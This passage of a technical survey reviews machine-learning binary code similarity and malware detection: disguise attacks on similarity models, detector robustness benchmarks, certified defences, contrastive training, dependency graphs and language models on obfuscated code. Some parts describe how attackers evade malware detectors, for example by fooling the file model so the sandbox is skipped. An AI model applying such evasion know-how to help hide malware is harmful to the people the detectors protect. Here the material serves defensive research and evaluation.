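Sauger and colleagues also disguised 60 vulnerable functions from FFmpeg, tcpdump and OpenSSL as their patched versions. Between 24% and 35% of them passed as patched and no longer matched the vulnerable original. The accuracy of VulSeeker, a model built to find known flaws, fell from 100% to 50%, and 26% of the functions passed as patched.

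These figures are close to the 50% accuracy and 25% mimicry that random guessing on each comparison would give. The attack removed the models' ability to tell the two versions apart, but there is little sign that it steered them toward the patched one. Zeek and Trex could barely do the task even without the disguise, with accuracies of 62% and 64%. The result is most worrying for models such as VulSeeker, Asm2Vec and CLAP, which had been almost perfect before the attack.

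### Whole-program malware detectors

A Windows program can hold a lot of extra data and still behave the same, so attackers of malware detectors have more room to make changes than attackers of function-level models. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 detectors trained on the same data. They attacked the detectors with up to 500 queries per program, making changes that ranged from a few header bytes to megabytes of added content. Their robustness score is the area under the curve of detection rate against the number of changed bytes, scaled so that 1 is best.

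| Detector | What it reads | F1 without attack | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | Features chosen by experts | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDNN | About 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | Up to 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | About 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | The file as an image | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The detectors perform almost equally well on ordinary files, so a high F1 there is not evidence of robustness. Part of BBDNN's score may come from its short input, which leaves out much of the content that an attacker adds to a large file.

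Commercial products usually combine several detectors. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built such a system from signatures, a model that analyzes the file and a model that analyzes its behavior in a sandbox. Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more often. To save computation, the system can stop early when the file model is confident, but this lets an attacker who fools that model avoid the sandbox.

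### Retraining on attacked samples

An obvious defence is to train the model on disguised functions. Sauger and colleagues did this with three models, using 5,000 functions disguised by Kelpie and an equal share of ordinary ones in each training batch. Applying the changes they report to the earlier scores gives these results for the top ten:

| Model | Original found | Target found | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
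| GMN | 40% → 50% | 57% → 13% | 39% → 5% |
| HermesSim | 15% → 76% | 28% → 29% | 18% → 10% |
| Zeek | 11% → 14% | 72% → 56% | 65% → 41% |

Sauger and colleagues conclude that only GMN became meaningfully more robust, because HermesSim still returned the target as often as before. But for an analyst searching for known malicious code, HermesSim improved most, since it now usually finds the original. This gain is 61 points in the paper's results table but 52 in its text. Zeek remained easy to mislead.

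The gains may not extend to other attacks. Retraining and testing both used Kelpie and drew target functions from the same set, so the models could have learned to recognize its changes or those particular targets.

Retraining may also have harmed ordinary matching. The study reports that AUC fell by 0.08 for GMN, 0.28 for HermesSim and 0.56 for Zeek, supposedly from the scores under attack. But Zeek's AUC under attack was already only 0.10, so it could not have fallen by 0.56. If the falls refer to undisguised functions instead, retraining made HermesSim and Zeek much worse at ordinary matching.

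Sauger and colleagues suggested other defenses, such as simplifying code before comparison and checking whether a function's structure fits its behavior, but did not test them.

### Defences with guarantees

Some malware detectors come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change their verdict. Many of them rely on voting. Suppose a detector splits a file into 12 pieces, classifies each separately, and labels 10 of them malicious. An attacker who can overwrite only three pieces can change at most three votes, which leaves a 7 to 5 majority and the same verdict. An attacker who can overwrite four could force a tie.

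Randomized smoothing applies the same idea to many randomly altered copies of the file. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random bytes from each copy, which gives a guarantee against a limited number of inserted, deleted or replaced bytes. An earlier method covered only replacements.

A guarantee of this kind does not imply good detection beyond its limit. In EXE-Bench, the plain BBDNN had a robustness score of 0.79, while its six certifiable versions scored 0.45 to 0.62. The certifiable versions of MalConv also did worse than the original. Certification helped two weaker networks slightly. The comparison should have favored the certifiable versions, because they were too slow to attack directly, so they faced only files made to fool other detectors.

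*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) certifies a limit on the distance between lists of features, which doesn't show how many changes to the program are safe. Its formula comes from a proof that assumes random noise on every feature, but its method sets some features to zero and adds noise to only a few of the rest, so the proof may not apply.

Their test results are weak evidence too. After a tool rewrote the malware, the ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of it and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. A large gap appeared only when the researchers randomly changed 40% of the feature groups, with the ordinary detector at 84.14% and the smoothed one at 99.60%. The smoothed detector had trained on that kind of noise, and an attacker would not choose changes at random.

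Gimenez and colleagues avoid a size limit. They observe that adding things to a finished program is easier than removing them. If a detector flags any program with at least three suspicious library calls, adding harmless calls cannot get a flagged program past it. Harmless calls can defeat a detector that uses the share of suspicious calls, because 20 of them reduce that share from 3 in 10 to 3 in 30. In general, if an attacker can only raise the values of a detector's features, and raising a value never lowers the detector's score, no number of changes will turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one.

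The table shows the downside of this. "Withstood" is the share of malware that all the detectors' checks still caught after eight attacks of up to a minute each.

| Detector | AUC | Withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, standard features | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| The same, retrained on attacked samples | 0.976 | about 95% |
| The same, without features that known attacks could lower | 0.938 | 100% |
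| Random forest, 40 features chosen to be hard to alter | 0.946 | 98.5% |
| Boosted trees that can only raise the score, same 40 features | 0.762 | 100% |

Only the detector in the last row has a guarantee, and its AUC is too low for most uses. The guarantee fails if the attacker has the malware's source code and can remove suspicious features. The other 100% result means only that these eight attacks failed. Retraining or careful choice of features is more practical, because each gave most of the protection with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

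### Testing a defence

A paper that claims robustness should state what the attacker knew, what counted as success and how much the attacker could change the code. Evaluations of similarity models should report all four outcomes, because a defence can reduce mimicry while the model still misses the original.

The tester should run new attacks against the defended model, designed by an attacker who knows about the defence. Old attack samples only show whether the model resists attacks designed for the earlier version. If the model was retrained, the tester should also use an attack method and target functions that were absent from training, and measure accuracy on unaltered code to check whether it has dropped.

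## Training on many compiled versions of the same function

Retraining on disguised functions is a form of contrastive training. A developer compiles each function in many ways, then trains the model to represent those versions as more similar to each other than to other functions. This works well for the kinds of variation in the training data, but much less reliably for others.

### The contrastive loss

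Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. The usual contrastive loss takes one function, a match and some non-matches. With *s*₊ as the function's similarity to the match, *s*ⱼ as its similarity to each candidate (the match included) and *T* as a constant called the temperature:

loss = −ln( exp(*s*₊ / *T*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*) )

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the match. Suppose that the temperature is 0.1, the match has a similarity of 0.8, and two non-matches have similarities of 0.6 and 0.2:

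| Candidate | Similarity | exp(similarity / 0.1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.88 |
| Non-match | 0.6 | 403 | 0.12 |
| Non-match | 0.2 | 7 | 0.002 |

The loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. Training pushes each non-match away in proportion to its probability, so the non-match with similarity 0.6 gets a push about 55 times as strong as the one with similarity 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the match's probability would be only 0.42, and the two pushes would be much closer in strength. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the candidates the model is most likely to confuse with the match.

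Non-matches usually come from the same training batch. *ViC* (2024), which trains a model to find machine code from text descriptions, treats the descriptions from all other pairs in the batch as non-matches. A batch of 1,000 pairs gives each function 999 non-matches with no extra embeddings to compute.

jTrans uses a simpler loss that compares one match with one non-match: max(0, *ε* − *s*₊ + *s*₋). Here *s*₋ is the similarity to the non-match, and *ε* is the lead that the match should have. With *ε* = 0.3, the non-match at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1, while the one at 0.2 gives zero and teaches the model nothing.

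### Hard negatives

If both non-matches in the example had a similarity of 0.2, the contrastive loss would be only 0.005. Most randomly chosen functions are this easy to reject, so developers look for hard negatives, which are non-matches that the model places close to the query. Hard negatives improve learning but take a lot of computation to find in a large data set, according to *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for Efficient Hard Negative Sampling in Contrastive Learning* (Deuser, Hausenblas and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method shortens embeddings to strings of bits, which are faster to compare. On text and images, it worked about as well as existing methods or better, with much less computation.

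The hardest "negative" may be a match, such as a copy of the function in another project or a version compiled at another optimization level. Training would then push the two matching functions apart. *ASAP* (2026), a paper on improving decompiler output, avoids part of this problem by counting all versions compiled from the same source as matches. If the candidate at 0.6 were another version of the query, the matches' combined probability would be 0.998 and the loss 0.002, so training would no longer push that version away.

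Another safeguard is to discard non-matches that look too similar. *Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining* (2024) cites evidence from text search that "hard but not-too-hard" negatives work better than the hardest ones. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a model for searching page images, keeps only non-matches whose similarity score is below 95% of the true match's score, and *CoRNStack* (2024) applies a comparable limit to source code.

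This rule could discard useful non-matches in compiled code. If the match has a similarity of 0.8, the limit is 0.76, and the rule keeps the non-match at 0.6. But if an O0 function and its O3 version have a similarity of only 0.4, the limit is 0.38, and the rule would discard that non-match. The model would then miss a chance to learn from its mistake of scoring a non-match above the true match. Labels from debugging data are a safer way to exclude other versions of the query, though they will not catch every pasted copy.

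### What each stage of jTrans contributes

Before contrastive training, jTrans learns from unlabeled machine code through two tasks. In one, it predicts hidden parts of instructions from the surrounding code. To restore a hidden `rdi` before a function call, for example, it has to learn where functions expect their arguments. In the other, it predicts where a jump leads, picking the right one of 512 possible positions 92.9% of the time. jTrans also links each jump to its destination by using the same learned parameters for both.

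It then trains on matching functions that GCC compiled at five optimization levels. The table shows recall@1 on BinaryCorp-3M with a pool of 10,000 functions, as reported in *jTrans* and *CLAP*. In the middle row, the pretrained model stays fixed and only one added layer learns from the matching functions.

| Training | O0, O3 | O0, Os | O1, Os | O1, O3 | O2, Os | O2, O3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
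| Pretraining only | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.430 | 0.622 | 0.345 |
| One added layer | 0.245 | 0.309 | 0.526 | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.644 | 0.456 |
| Whole model | 0.376 | 0.443 | 0.586 | 0.580 | 0.585 | 0.661 | 0.539 |

Training on compiled versions more than quadrupled recall between O0 and O3 but added only four points between O2 and O3. It reduced the effect of optimization but didn't remove it, since recall for the hardest pair remained far below recall for the easiest. The added layer alone produced more than half of the average gain. The pretrained model evidently already contained much of the information it needed, but its embeddings didn't give that information enough weight.

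Removing the information about jumps lowered recall@1 by 7.3% on average. That experiment removed both the jump destinations and the link between jumps and destinations, so it can't show how much the prediction task contributes on its own. *jTrans* also has no version trained to match functions without pretraining, which would be needed to measure the value of pretraining.

### CLAP's text descriptions

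CLAP starts with the same two pretraining tasks, then learns to match machine code with English descriptions. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to describe 2.6 million source functions, trained a smaller language model on half of those descriptions, and used it to write more, for a total of 195 million pairs of machine code and text. Because the descriptions come from source code, versions of a function from different compilers can share the same description. Training brings the embeddings of these versions closer together by moving each toward the embedding of their shared description.

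The descriptions were usable but imperfect. Five experts scored 50 descriptions from each model on a scale of 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 averaged 3.14 and the smaller model averaged 3.00.

Each training batch had 65,536 pairs, so some non-matches were probably hard even without a separate search for hard ones. Starting from the pretrained model rather than from scratch made the loss fall faster and improved the matching of code to text. But this comparison covered at most one pass through the data and used much smaller batches, so it is better evidence of a faster start than of a better final model. Pretraining took less than a tenth as much compute as the text stage.

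*CLAP* credits the text for its lead of about 49 points in recall@1 over the jTrans model that was only pretrained. But CLAP also keeps text strings and constants that jTrans replaces with placeholders, reads longer functions, and learned from six compiler versions instead of GCC alone. The paper compares CLAP's network before and after the text stage only by plotting its embeddings of 500 functions with ten purposes. The embeddings were almost disordered before that stage and grouped by purpose after it. The paper gives no recall@1 for the network before the text stage, so it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the text.

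### Making the control-flow graph less useful

A model can learn a shortcut from its training set even if every label is right. In *Improving ML-based Binary Function Similarity Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled 400,000 pairs from the BinaryCorp-3M training set five times. Different functions with the same control-flow graph made up only about 0.3% of the pairs, while matching functions with the same graph made up 8–11%. A model that called every pair with identical graphs a match would therefore be right on about 97% of those pairs.

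To remove this shortcut, the researchers took 50,000 pairs of different functions and gave both functions in each pair the same graph by adding empty blocks and branches that never run. These additions did not change the functions' behavior. This makes the pairs hard negatives, at least for a model that relies on the graph.

They added the pairs to the original training set and trained six existing models for five more passes. The middle columns show the change in recall@1 on unaltered functions, with a pool of 32. The last column comes from a separate test described below.

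| Model | Average gain (%) | Largest gain on one pair of levels (%) | Errors after block splitting, pool of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMN | 7.7 | 12.7 | 46.1% → 32.8% |
| Gemini | 6.5 | 10.8 | 51.6% → 46.1% |
| GraphEmb | 4.2 | 5.4 | 57.3% → 38.7% |
| DEXTER | 3.9 | 7.1 | 62.8% → 53.1% |
| OrderMatters | 2.1 | 3.5 | 50.5% → 28.8% |
| XBA | 0.8 | 1.6 | 65.2% → 62.0% |

Another five passes on the original data alone changed recall@1 by at most 0.3%, so the gains came from the altered pairs and not from longer training. No model lost accuracy on any pair of optimization levels. GMN gained 12.7% between O0 and O3 but only 1.8% between O2 and O3, which is consistent with the altered pairs helping most where the graphs differ most. A pool of 32 is very small, so the gains in a realistic search could be quite different.

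For the last column, the researchers split blocks in two and sometimes added a new branch between the halves. An error means that the true match ranked first before the change but not after it. All six models improved, although they had not trained on split blocks. The alteration was only partly new, because the added branches resemble the ones added in training.

The retrained models still made many errors. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave queries a different control-flow graph. SAFE, Trex and jTrans, which do not use that graph as their main input, had error rates of only 2.5–4.1% in a pool of 128, without any special training. If changed graphs are the main concern, choosing a different input may help more than retraining. However, a different input can also introduce a new weakness. Uhm and colleagues found that reordering blocks defeated BinShot.

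In *Improving Binary Code Similarity Transformer Models by Semantics-Driven Instruction Deemphasis*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2023) identified instructions that models relied on too heavily, deleted them from the data and continued training. Performance rose by up to 14.4% in the hardest cases, where the test code may have differed from the training code. This is some of the better evidence for gains on unfamiliar code, but the gains came from removing misleading instructions rather than adding more compiled versions.

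### Training on obfuscated versions

The same approach can pair ordinary functions with obfuscated ones. *Context-Aware Functional Modeling for Android Third-Party Library Detection* (2026) compiles each training app twice, once plainly and once with code removal, optimization and obfuscation, then matches methods across the two builds using the compiler's record of renamed methods. Training uses only methods that remain separate in both builds, so the model sees no examples of methods merged into others, which are among the hardest to find.

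*ShieldedCode* (2026) applies contrastive training to code protected by virtualization. It reports higher recall@1 and MRR than earlier similarity models and general language models at every optimization level. These scores do not measure how well the model would handle an unfamiliar protector, which would have its own interpreter and bytecode.

Kwon and Koo's results give reason for caution. After training on OLLVM code, BinShot missed most true matches in Tigress code, though an unfamiliar compiler probably caused part of that loss.

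### Variation seen and not seen in training

Training on a single optimization level can leave a model nearly useless on the others. *Disa* (2025), on neural disassembly, found that models trained on O0 code were extremely weak at finding where functions begin at other levels. Training on several levels addresses this problem, but a change of word size can still defeat the model. Shi and colleagues measured recall@1 in a pool of 10,000, with inlining off and one kind of setting changed at a time:

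| Model | Optimization level | Compiler and version | 32-bit or 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PalmTree | 0.428 | 0.417 | 0.023 |
| jTrans | 0.569 | 0.568 | 0.058 |
| CLAP | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.254 |
| GMN | 0.647 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| HermesSim | 0.946 | 0.959 | 0.977 |
| DEJINA | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.961 |

CLAP was trained on different compilers and optimization levels but not on different word sizes, and its recall fell from more than 0.8 to 0.254. Missing training data does not fully explain the drop, because PalmTree and jTrans did even worse after Shi and colleagues trained them on their own BinAtlas data, which contains both 32-bit and 64-bit code. All three models read instructions, whose registers and addresses change with word size. GMN, HermesSim and DEJINA use graphs or pseudocode and had no such drop. Training on more versions may therefore help little if the model's input changes too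 much between them.

Inlining also limits what training can achieve. Shi and colleagues trained every model except CLAP with inlining off, which may explain some of the recall that HermesSim and DEJINA lost when inlining was on. But CLAP, which was trained on ordinary package builds, lost slightly more.

The failures suggest that a more basic problem is how little code two versions of a function can share after inlining. Where the compiler had inlined different callees into the two versions, Shi and colleagues measured how much code came from callees that only one version contained. Relative to the functions' average size, this code amounted to 73% in HermesSim's failures and 78% in DEJINA's, compared with 24% across all queries with such differences. Training a model to treat versions that differ this much as equal could also teach it to accept wrong matches.

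### Side effects on other tasks

A model trained only to match different builds of the same function may learn too little about the differences between programs. *FAIR* (2023), a model for intermediate representations, therefore does not use optimization levels to create its matching pairs. The paper argues that training on such pairs would teach the model to recognize one source program under different settings, whereas many later tasks involve different programs compiled with the same settings.

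Valenzuela and Kinder added call graphs to jTrans and CLAP and found that better function search did not necessarily lead to better results on other binary analysis tasks. Anyone who plans to use the embeddings for another task, such as classifying malware, should test them on that task before and after the additional training.

### The cost in compilations and data

| Data | Source code | Settings | Result |
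|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryCorp, for jTrans | Nearly 10,000 projects | 5 | 48,130 binaries, about 26 million functions |
| CLAP | Ubuntu packages | 30 | 195 million pairs of code and text |
| BinAtlas | 20 projects | 320 | 12,453 binaries, 27.8 million functions before filtering |

CLAP's compilation took three months on a 96-core server, and the researchers had 32 A100 graphics processors for training and experiments. jTrans used a server with eight. Compiling at scale also takes engineering work. In many projects, requesting a different optimization level has no effect, so BinaryCorp was built with modified compilers that enforced the level. The tool that strips function names was also modified, because the names were needed for labels. Wang and colleagues added much less data to an existing training set, only 50,000 altered pairs, but producing these pairs requires source code.

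The number of possible matching pairs grows much faster than the number of compilations. Five versions of a function give 10 pairs, 30 give 435, and 320 give 51,040. Fan and colleagues point out that some optimization levels barely change the binary, so many of those pairs add little. In Wang and colleagues' samples, 15–21% of the matching pairs had identical control-flow graphs.

A developer who can run 10,000 builds could compile 2,000 projects with five settings each, or about 31 projects with 320 settings each. *jTrans* argues for more projects, because many builds of a few packages contain too many similar functions. But using the same five settings for every project leaves most kinds of variation out of training. Compiling each of the 2,000 projects with five settings drawn at random from the 320 would cover both many programs and many settings in the same number of builds, although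 none of these studies compared the three designs.

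## Using execution traces and intermediate representations

When the word size changed, training on more compiled versions did little to help models that take instructions as input. Another remedy is an input that depends less on the exact instructions and more on what they do. Developers have tried four approaches: learning from emulated runs, building a graph of how operations depend on one another, simplifying an intermediate representation, and comparing the values or formulas that code produces.

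### What normalization can and cannot remove

Pei, Xuan and colleagues (2020), in *Trex*, give an example in which an obfuscator replaces adding 1 with subtracting −1. In simplified form:

| Plain | Obfuscated |
|---|---|
| `mov eax, [x]` | `mov eax, [x]` |
| | `mov ecx, -1` |
| `add eax, 1` | `sub eax, ecx` |
| `mov [x], eax` | `mov [x], eax` |

Both versions store the same result for every starting value of `x`. If `x` holds 5, for example, both store 6. Normalization, which rewrites code by fixed rules, can also give them the same dependency graph. One rule replaces `ecx` with its known value, which leaves `eax − (−1)`. Another turns the subtraction of a negative number into an addition. In both graphs, a load and the constant 1 then feed an addition, which feeds a store.

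These rules do not undo mixed Boolean-arithmetic. An addition rewritten with XOR and AND, as in the Tigress example, has no known values to substitute and no negative constants, so its graph still has four operations instead of one. Comparing graphs might therefore miss a match that comparing outputs would find. Adding a rule for this identity would help only until the obfuscator used a different identity.

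### Trex: learning from emulated runs

Trex learns the effects of instructions before it learns to match functions:

1. An emulator fills the registers and memory with random values and executes the function's instructions in order, skipping jumps and calls that lead outside the function. It does this three times with different values, for at most 30 seconds each.
2. The model sees the instructions and values with some parts hidden, and predicts the hidden parts. For example, if `eax` is 2, the instructions `lea ecx, [eax+4]` and `lea ecx, [eax+eax*2]` both put 6 in `ecx`. Predicting such values encourages the model to represent the two instructions similarly.
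3. The model then trains on matching and non-matching functions, using only their instructions.

Trex doesn't run the functions it compares in a search. During training, emulation may miss some of a function's code, but other functions usually contain the same kinds of instructions.

Removing the recorded values from pretraining lowered AUC by 7.2%, and removing pretraining lowered it by 15.7%. The values therefore account for slightly less than half of pretraining's benefit, and the rest comes from predicting hidden instructions. The test was fairly easy because the final stage of training used other functions from the same project as the test functions.

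### HermesSim: a graph of dependencies

He, Lin and colleagues, in *Code is not Natural Language*, argue that a model should not have to learn facts that ordinary program analysis can supply. HermesSim's graph has three kinds of edges:

- **Data:** one operation uses a value that another produced.
- **Control:** a branch decides which block runs next.
- **Effect:** two operations must stay in order even though neither uses the other's result. For example, a write to memory may have to come before a call, because the called function might read that memory.

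The graph represents each instruction as separate parts and omits registers that only carry a value from one operation to the next. Swapping two independent instructions or choosing another register does not change the graph.

He et al. tested each addition separately, keeping the rest of the model the same, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows recall@1 with a pool of 10,000.

| Graph | All settings vary | 64-bit x86, compiler and level vary |
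|---|---|---|
| Control-flow graph, best version | 0.337 | 0.390 |
| Data edges between instructions | 0.374 | 0.428 |
| Control edges added | 0.386 | 0.436 |
| Effect edges added | 0.401 | 0.442 |
| Instructions split into parts | 0.413 | 0.464 |
| Value-carrying registers removed | 0.438 | 0.481 |

When all settings vary, the full graph's recall@1 is about ten points higher than the control-flow graph's. The last stage of the network, which combines the graph's nodes into one embedding, matters as much. With a simpler version of that stage, the full graph's recall@1 fell from 0.438 to 0.326, below the control-flow graph's score in the table.

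Some compiler choices still affect the graph. O0 code keeps many variables on the stack, and accessing them there can add effect edges that the optimized version lacks. He et al. suggest removing redundant loads and stores first, but have not implemented this.

### VexIR2Vec and Zeek: simplifying a lifted representation

VexIR2Vec translates machine code into VEX, an intermediate representation that supports several processors. Translation alone doesn't make two versions of the same code match, because VEX has about 100 ways to write an addition, and a single ARM addition becomes five VEX operations.

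VenkataKeerthy and colleagues therefore simplify the code in stages. They take random paths through the control-flow graph until they have visited every block at least twice. They merge operations that differ only in size, such as 8-bit and 32-bit additions, and replace specific registers and constants with general labels. They then remove redundant copies, repeated calculations, and unnecessary loads and stores. The model adds up the embeddings of the remaining instructions, so their order has no effect.

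These simplifications can change what the program does. VexIR2Vec deletes a value if nothing on the same path uses it, even if code elsewhere needs it. This is acceptable for comparison because nobody will run the simplified code, but it can erase a real difference between two functions.

In search, VexIR2Vec reached a mean average precision of 0.76, 46% higher than the nearest competitor. Mean average precision is highest when all true matches rank near the top. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalization, because VexIR2Vec also uses text strings and the names of library calls. The data came from only seven projects.

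Zeek also lifts functions to an intermediate representation, then builds graphs of how data moves through them. EXHIB doesn't test a version of Zeek without this input, so it doesn't isolate the input's effect either.

### PEM: comparing the values that code produces

Unrelated functions can look alike when run on the same random input. Xu, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, give the example of the Unix commands `cat` and `touch`, whose main functions begin by reading command-line options. If the input is 173, which isn't a valid option for either command, both run their error-handling code.

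PEM gets past such checks by forcing branches:

1. It gives every input of a function the same value, such as 173, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter. It repeats this with other values, which are the same for all functions.
2. It interprets the function and records values that compilers seldom change, such as those read from or written to global memory.
3. It forces one branch to go the other way and runs the function again, with a budget of 400 such runs. It limits loops to 20 passes.
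4. It compares the collections of values recorded for the two functions.

This works only if PEM forces corresponding branches in both versions. It ranks branch conditions by the difference between the two numbers they compare, and mostly chooses conditions near the top or bottom of the ranking. Suppose that a compiler removes each condition with probability *t*, inserts a new one just before it with probability *q*, and otherwise leaves it alone with probability *r* = 1 − *t* − *q*. The probability that the *k*-th smallest condition keeps its rank is

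*P*ₖ = *r* Σᵢ C(*k* − 1, 2*i*) C(2*i*, *i*) *r*^(*k* − 1 − 2*i*) *t*^*i* *q*^*i*

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and *i* runs from 0 to (*k* − 1)/2, rounded down. A condition keeps its rank if it stays unchanged and the number of conditions removed below it equals the number inserted below it. If *t* and *q* are both 0.1, the smallest condition keeps its rank with probability 0.80, the third smallest with 0.53 and the tenth smallest with 0.25. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, always choosing the most extreme conditions led to equivalent paths 80–90% of the time.

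PEM's precision on complex cases was 96%, compared with 76% for a tool that generates many inputs without forcing branches and 69% for one that forces execution until it has covered every instruction. These comparisons nearly isolate the effect of how PEM chooses paths, although the tools also differ in other ways.

Bogus control flow could be a problem for PEM, because its ranking of branches is justified on the assumption that transformations don't add unrelated conditions. For example, an opaque predicate might divide *x*(*x* + 1) by 2 and compare the remainder with 0. The remainder is always 0, so the difference between the compared values is the smallest possible, and PEM would probably force that branch and record values from the junk code.

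BinMatch, by Hu and colleagues, runs the known function on real test cases, then emulates every candidate with the values recorded during that run. This is more likely than using random inputs to execute the function's main logic, but someone has to supply the test cases.

### Comparing formulas

Symbolic execution replaces the inputs with symbols and produces formulas. Both versions in the first example give *x* + 1 after simplification. sem2vec trains a model on formulas from short paths through a function. *SemDiff* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) symbolically executes only key instructions, turns the results into a graph and compares the graphs by hashing. It beat existing tools on 2,106 binaries, but the evaluation compared complete tools, so it doesn't show how much the formulas contributed.

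How the formulas are compared also matters. Haq and Caballero describe tools that store each formula as a tree and count the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. This method can handle reordered terms but takes more computation than comparing hashes. It would still find differences between *x* + *y* and its mixed Boolean-arithmetic version, which an equivalence check could prove equal.

### Cost per function

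Fan and colleagues timed several of these models on the same computer. The averages below, in milliseconds per function, are their total times divided by the 309,524 functions in EXHIB's standard test set. SAFE and Gemini are included for comparison.

| Model | Preparing the input | Running the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 8.6 | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| HermesSim | 12.5 | 15.4 | 27.9 |
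| Trex | 2.5 | 113.5 | 116.0 |
| Zeek | 303.1 | 0.2 | 303.3 |

At these rates, processing the 3.7 million firmware functions in Shi and colleagues' search would take about 80 minutes with SAFE, 29 hours with HermesSim, five days with Trex and 13 days with Zeek. Zeek spends almost all of its time on preparation, so a faster graphics processor would hardly speed it up.

The timing figures are uncertain. Pei and colleagues found Trex up to eight times faster than SAFE, whereas in EXHIB it was about 90 times slower. He and colleagues report 3.6 milliseconds per function for HermesSim, but the same calculation on EXHIB's contest entries gives about 11 seconds per function for HermesSim and 19 for Trex. The time must therefore depend on more than the number of functions, perhaps on the number of pairs that each test scores. Anyone planning a large search would do well to time a sample first.

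VenkataKeerthy and colleagues report that VexIR2Vec is about 3.1 times faster than SAFE. PEM may have to interpret a function hundreds of times, but it uses the same inputs for every function, so a user can store and reuse the results. BinMatch has to emulate the candidates again for each new query, because their inputs come from the query's own run.

### What "semantic" means for these models

HermesSim leads on recompiled code, but its AUC is only 0.70 on independently written code because its graph describes how a function calculates its result. Haq and Caballero consider code semantically similar if it has similar effects, and equivalent if it produces the same final state, regardless of the steps in between. By that standard, HermesSim measures whether functions work in similar ways more than whether they have similar effects.

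Compilers can also change the algorithm. Clang, for example, replaced Godbolt's summation loop with arithmetic that needs no loop. GCC kept the loop, so the two versions have different control-flow graphs, and simplifying short sequences of instructions would not make them match.

Pei and colleagues define functions as similar if they have the same input–output behavior, but use a narrower rule for training labels: functions are similar only if they come from the same source code. This trains a model to recognize different compilations of one program, but gives it no examples of different programs that do the same job.

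Trex's better results on independently written contest programs are weak evidence that run-time traces help a model recognize a different algorithm. Fan and colleagues credit the traces, but Trex uses them only in pretraining, so it had no record of what the contest programs did when run. SAFE and Gemini, which use no traces, did about as well.

### Decompiled code and surrounding functions

Models can also use program analysis by reading pseudocode, since a decompiler has already tracked values and reconstructed loops. In Shi and colleagues' 2025 tests across optimization levels, the pseudocode-based DEJINA slightly outscored HermesSim, and combining the two worked better than either alone on firmware. This is some of the best evidence that pseudocode and HermesSim's input complement each other, although DEJINA also benefits from a model pretrained on source code.

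Other recent work adds information from outside the function. According to Security Boulevard (2026), BinEnhance builds a graph whose nodes start with an existing model's embeddings, and compares the data that functions use. Adding it to HermesSim, Trex and three other models raised mean average precision from 53.6% to 69.7%. Like the gain from Valenzuela and Kinder's call graphs, this suggests that even a detailed description of one function leaves out useful context.

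### Choosing a route

| Task | Reasonable choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a large collection of recompiled code | HermesSim, with DEJINA if decompilation works well | Errors in lifting or decompilation |
| Training with little computing power | VexIR2Vec | Simplification may erase real differences |
| Checking a short list of candidates | PEM or symbolic execution | Cost, unreached code and artificial paths |
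| Checking candidates against a function with good test cases | BinMatch | Tests cover only some behavior |
| Finding independently written equivalents | No reliable choice; compare outputs where possible | Low recall |

Trex is harder to recommend for a new search system because HermesSim was both faster and more accurate on EXHIB's recompiled code. In He and colleagues' search of 62,605 firmware functions, HermesSim found about 38 of 43 known matches compiled for a different processor, while Trex found none. An analyst who has the source code can avoid much of this problem by compiling the query for the firmware's processor. Pei and colleagues compiled their vulnerable functions for both ARM and MIPS before using Trex to search firmware.

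Lifting errors often come from indirect jumps, whose destinations the program computes as it runs. If the disassembler misses a destination, whole blocks may be missing from the function for every model that uses its output. If it finds the blocks but not the jumps to them, HermesSim loses edges, while a model that reads a plain list of instructions is unaffected. Comparing the number of blocks and edges before and after lifting can reveal some of these failures. The equivalent test for PEM or BinMatch is to measure the share of each function's blocks that ran, because two functions may match only because both stopped at the same error check.

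## Using general language models on optimized and obfuscated code

A similarity model can only score how alike two functions are, whereas a general language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, can read assembly or pseudocode and summarize the function, suggest a name for it, point out a flaw or rewrite it as source code. However, the model can give the same fluent answer whether it read the code carefully or made a plausible guess.

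### What the model relies on

Suppose a function receives data from the network, compares it with a stored value and contains the text "bad password". A reader could call it a login check without following a single calculation. Language models can use the same clues, but each way of altering a program removes some of them:

| Clue | Stripping | Optimization | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function and variable names | Removes most | Can remove whole variables | Some tools scramble the rest |
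| Library calls | Hides the names of routines built into the file, but not of those in shared libraries | Replaces some calls with ordinary instructions | Some tools hide which routine a call reaches |
| Text strings | No effect | Little effect | Some tools encrypt them until the program runs |
| Familiar patterns, such as a loop over an array | No effect | Rewrites many | Flattening, bogus control flow and substitution disguise them |

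OLLVM's three standard obfuscations affect only the last row. A model that does well on OLLVM code may therefore be relying on strings and library calls that another obfuscator would hide.

How much names matter depends on the task. Kohli and colleagues tested eight decompilation methods on stripped and unstripped programs. For the three best methods, stripping changed the share of functions that passed their tests by at most 0.01. For the fourth-best, it fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Names should matter least in this kind of test, because code can run correctly with meaningless names.

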